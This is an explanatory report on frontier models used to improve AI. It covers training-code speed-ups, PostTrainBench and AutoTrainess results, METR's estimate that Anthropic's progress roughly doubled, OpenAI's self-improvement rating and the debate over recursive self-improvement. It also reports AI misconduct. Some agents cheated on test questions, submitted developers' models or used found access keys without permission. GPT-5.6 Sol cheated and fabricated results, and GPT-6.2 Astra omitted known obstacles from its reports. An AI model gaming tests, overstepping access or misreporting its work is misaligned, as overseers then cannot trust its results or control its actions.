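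## What frontier models have achieved when set to improve models

Most improvers described so far worked on small models or on their own harnesses. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, also use them to help build their successors. How well this works depends on how precisely the task defines an improvement.

### Making training code faster

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has given successive models the same starting program, which trains a small language model, and asked them to make it run faster. By Anthropic's own measurements, the best speed-up was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

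If the original program took 100 minutes, a speed-up of 3 would cut that to 33 minutes and a speed-up of 52 would cut it to just under 2. A researcher could then fit about 17 times as many runs into a day with the larger speed-up as with the smaller one. But a speed-up that large is possible only if the starting program wastes most of its time. The code that companies use to train their largest models has much less waste to remove. AlphaEvolve's improvements to code of that kind cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

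### Training a small model for a set task

PostTrainBench covers more of the work of building a model. It tests post-training, the further training that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up, in which an agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular benchmark. The agent has to find or write the training data, choose a method, run the training and hand over a finished model. PostTrainBench uses four base models and seven benchmarks, which cover maths, science, health, coding, conversation and the use of software tools.

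The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' own post-training gained less. If that post-training gained 50 points on one benchmark and 10 on another, each point on the second counts five times as much, so an agent gets equal credit for gaining 25 points on the first and 5 on the second. An agent's overall progress from the base models' score towards that of the developers' versions is therefore the plain average of the share of the gap it closed on each benchmark.

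The base models score 7.53 and the developers' versions 51.14. The table gives the agents' scores, with the share of that gap they closed in brackets. Codex and OpenCode are two harnesses for coding agents:

| Agent | Command line only | With AutoTrainess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.21 (36%) | 26.94 (45%) |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71 (28%) | 23.35 (36%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13 (11%) | 19.58 (28%) |

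The developers were not limited to ten hours on one GPU, as the agents were, but they had to make a single model that was good at many things. An agent can train for one benchmark at a time, which sometimes lets it beat the developers' version. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a benchmark for calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

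The same paper reports that some agents cheated by training on the test questions, some by downloading the developers' finished model instead of training one, and some by using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. An agent that submitted the developers' models every time without being caught would score 51.14, almost twice the best result in the table.

AutoTrainess gives agents human-written procedures and tools for preparing data, training models, evaluating them and keeping a log. It also sets the training software in advance, because agents working from a bare command line often made mistakes such as putting the data in the wrong format. The procedures helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash about as much as replacing it with GPT-5.4 did. An agent's apparent skill at improving models can therefore come partly from experience that people have written down for it.

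Even with this help, few attempts succeeded. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 kept 7 of the 111 candidates it trained and tested with AutoTrainess, and 5 of 86 with the command line alone. Removing parts of AutoTrainess had surprisingly large effects. On one base model, the full system scored 32.6 and the plain command line 26.7, but the score fell to 20.2 when Yu and colleagues removed only the training procedures. The remaining procedures may work badly without the missing ones, or scores may vary a lot between runs.

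These results support the fourth premise in a limited form. The stronger language model was better at improving models when the harness, the models to be trained and the time limit were the same. But the trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, and none of them went on to train the next model.

### Research without a score

An agent on PostTrainBench can try a hundred candidate models and keep the one with the highest benchmark score. Much research has no such score, because part of the work is deciding which result would answer the question.

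For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

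Two cases are weak evidence of how often agents fail. If agents produced acceptable work 30% of the time, they would still fail both times in 49% of such pairs. The judges had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. The study is better evidence of where the difficulty lies, because the agents could write the code and run the experiments but the papers still fell short.

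### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Tests of single tasks can't show how much AI speeds up a whole company's research. METR, which had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated, studied this inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

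The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 means that if the index used to rise by 10 points a year, it now rises by 19. The ratio depends on which models and methods go into the calculation:

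| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier published estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| Range over alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The unreleased models matter because they are the most recent data points. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026.

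METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic gave METR figures for training compute in many areas of its work, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the parts Anthropic removed from the published report include the detailed description of the data. Anthropic may well have used more compute for each new model, but if compute grew no faster than before, it contributed no more to each year's progress than before.

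In that case, everything else must have become more than 1.9 times as fast. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing compute and half from better methods and data. If the compute half continued at the same pace, the other half would have to become 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

METR's estimate applies to what it calls well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on less clearly defined work may be slower. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports the same caveat. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. METR's figure is lower, at 1.4, when it includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier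 scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Readers cannot check the central judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

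The outside assessment corrected Anthropic's own account. In a public document in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

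The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to how fast its research accelerates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

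METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, an 80% share means that AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. This help comes mainly from people working with AI systems. Bot Mutiny notes METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

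The most dramatic evidence comes from informal polls and is also the weakest. In October, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

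Staff surveys had drawn similar objections before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question produced an earlier figure of 4 and how long people spent answering it. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that another staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because its sample was small and because of how its questions were framed.

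People may also overrate AI because it lets them do extra tasks that were hardly worth doing. METR (2026) therefore asked users of AI tools about speed and value separately, defining value as what they or their managers would find useful. By their own estimates, which could still be too high, AI made respondents' work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026.

Anthropic says that its contributors added 8 times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, concludes from several economic models that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree.

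Suppose half the work on a project is coding, and coding becomes instantaneous while the other half takes as long as before. Researchers would finish twice as many projects and write twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that the other work also became faster or that each project now contains more code. Kwa's result depends on a line of code being as useful and concise as it was before 2025. If agents write longer programs for the same purpose, or researchers test many more ideas but few are good, output may have risen much less.

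The timing of the acceleration suggests a different cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compares Anthropic with OpenAI on the public version of the index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic began large-scale training of this kind later than OpenAI, that would explain its doubling without any help from coding agents. Nobody credited agents with OpenAI's doubling, because they were not good enough in 2024.

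Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the public index, found that on three measures reasoning models started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Several changes happened within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so the analysis cannot isolate the cause. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably had a large influence in late 2025. Its 80% figure is for October 2026, after AI's contribution had grown.

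### Compute for experiments

METR's finding about training compute leaves another kind of compute unexplained. Companies also use chips to test ideas on smaller models before the main training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, since ideas are of little use until someone tests them. He uses a simple model:

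progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, because 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. If compute stays fixed, doubling labour multiplies progress by only 1.46, and doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. The same acceleration could therefore come from a very large contribution from AI, or from a moderate one combined with much more compute.

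In this model, when a company increases labour and compute at the same rate, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Applied to METR's figure, this split attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI (0.55 × 80%) and 36% to experiment compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of the argument, highlights its weakest assumption, that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last. If compute becomes sharply more expensive as a company buys more, Anthropic will have bought less of it, and AI will account for more of the acceleration.

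Some of the evidence METR collected supports the idea that researchers now run many more experiments. One Anthropic researcher it interviewed reported being limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

The disagreement is partly about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, it is reasonable to credit AI with the whole gain. But the distinction between AI's own work and extra compute still matters for self-improvement, because extra compute requires someone to keep paying for chips.

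### The companies' own measures

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads", with people supervising. In a September 2026 post, it put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends on those models' judgement. It also doesn't measure how much progress the work produces. If Claude mostly leads the less important or better-defined parts of the research, the 26% is compatible with METR's finding that AI could not make highly significant contributions to key training stages on its own.

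Two measurements are too few to extrapolate from safely. If the share of work led by Claude keeps rising by 25 points every six months from 26%, it will reach 51% in February 2027 and 76% in August. If instead the ratio of Claude-led work to other work grows by the same factor as it did between the two measurements, the share will reach about 92% in February.

In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement. It was the first model with that rating that OpenAI released outside the company. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not reach the threshold. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines High as an effect equal to giving each OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next threshold, Critical, requires either fully automated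 AI research or progress fast enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A doubled pace, like the one METR found at Anthropic, would be well short of that fivefold speedup.

OpenAI's description of the rating, quoted by thezvi, names five tests:

| Test | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
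| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model on a given task within a fixed budget |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train models for data competitions and rank well on held-out examples |

Each test has a correct answer or a number to improve, but the definition of High concerns the model's effect on researchers' work. A model could do very well on all five tests without judging well which experiments are worth running. OpenAI can also draw on its experience of using the model internally, and thezvi considers the tests adequate only when combined with that experience.

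GPT-6.2 Astra improved greatly on the NanoGPT test, a task in the same family as autoresearch. A METR analysis of a public contest of this kind, summarised on the website 4o4-ai, gives reasons to be cautious about such gains. The contest's model has only 124 million parameters, and pretraining is only one part of building a model. The public record also lists the ideas that worked but not those that failed, so it doesn't show how many trials an improvement took.

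OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In research, such omissions carry the same risk as GPT-5.6 Sol's fabricated results.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A doubled pace is not yet compounding, since it may simply stay doubled, and the evidence so far is consistent with very different futures. Let one unit be the progress that a company used to make in a year, and suppose that its last two units of progress raised its pace from 1 unit a year to 2. The table shows how the pace would develop under three assumptions about the units that follow:

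| Effect of further progress on the pace | Pace after one year | Pace after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every two units add half as much as the two before | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Every two units add 1, as before | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Every two units double the pace, as before | 6.5 | no finite value |

The pace never exceeds 3 under the first assumption, but under the last it becomes infinite after about 17 months, so the pattern would have to break before then. All three assumptions give the same result for the past, when two units took the pace from 1 to 2, and we cannot tell them apart using a measured ratio with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

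People who expect AI systems to take over AI research soon generally assume that the recent trend will continue or steepen. thezvi writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. thezvi also quotes Benjamin Todd, who infers from Anthropic's index that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In support, they can cite METR, which saw no significant obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months. But METR is not confident in this assessment, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information.

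The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he estimates that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is to sustain itself. Such an estimate depends on how much of the present progress is credited to AI. The feedback is already substantial if most of the acceleration comes from AI, as METR guesses, but it is smaller if much of the acceleration comes from a late switch to reasoning models or from extra hardware.

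The two sides also disagree about the role of experiments. By Tadepalli's formula, quadrupling the pace with the same experiment compute would take about 12 times as much research labour. People who expect AI to supply almost unlimited labour will not find this discouraging, but those who expect good ideas to become harder to find will, because the formula calculates how much more work the company can do and assumes that each piece of work stays as productive as before.

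It is unclear how far benchmark results represent research. The strongest results come from work with a computable score, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at work without one. This gap will not hold up self-improvement for long if deciding what to investigate is a small part of building better models, or if models soon learn to do it. Otherwise, people will remain the slowest step, however quickly AI writes and runs the code.

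Forecasters had not expected this much acceleration so early. thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, a measure that combines hardware with better methods, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of prediction, gave an 8% chance. METR's factor of about 2 measures something else, so it does not confirm or refute these forecasts, but it makes the 8% estimate harder to defend.

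Later measurements could distinguish between some of the explanations. If Anthropic sped up only because it adopted reasoning training, later than OpenAI did, its pace should settle at about twice the old rate, as OpenAI's did. If AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, even if compute for experiments grows no faster than before. Testing this requires data on experiment compute, which companies keep confidential, and benchmarks with room for higher scores, which Anthropic is running out of.
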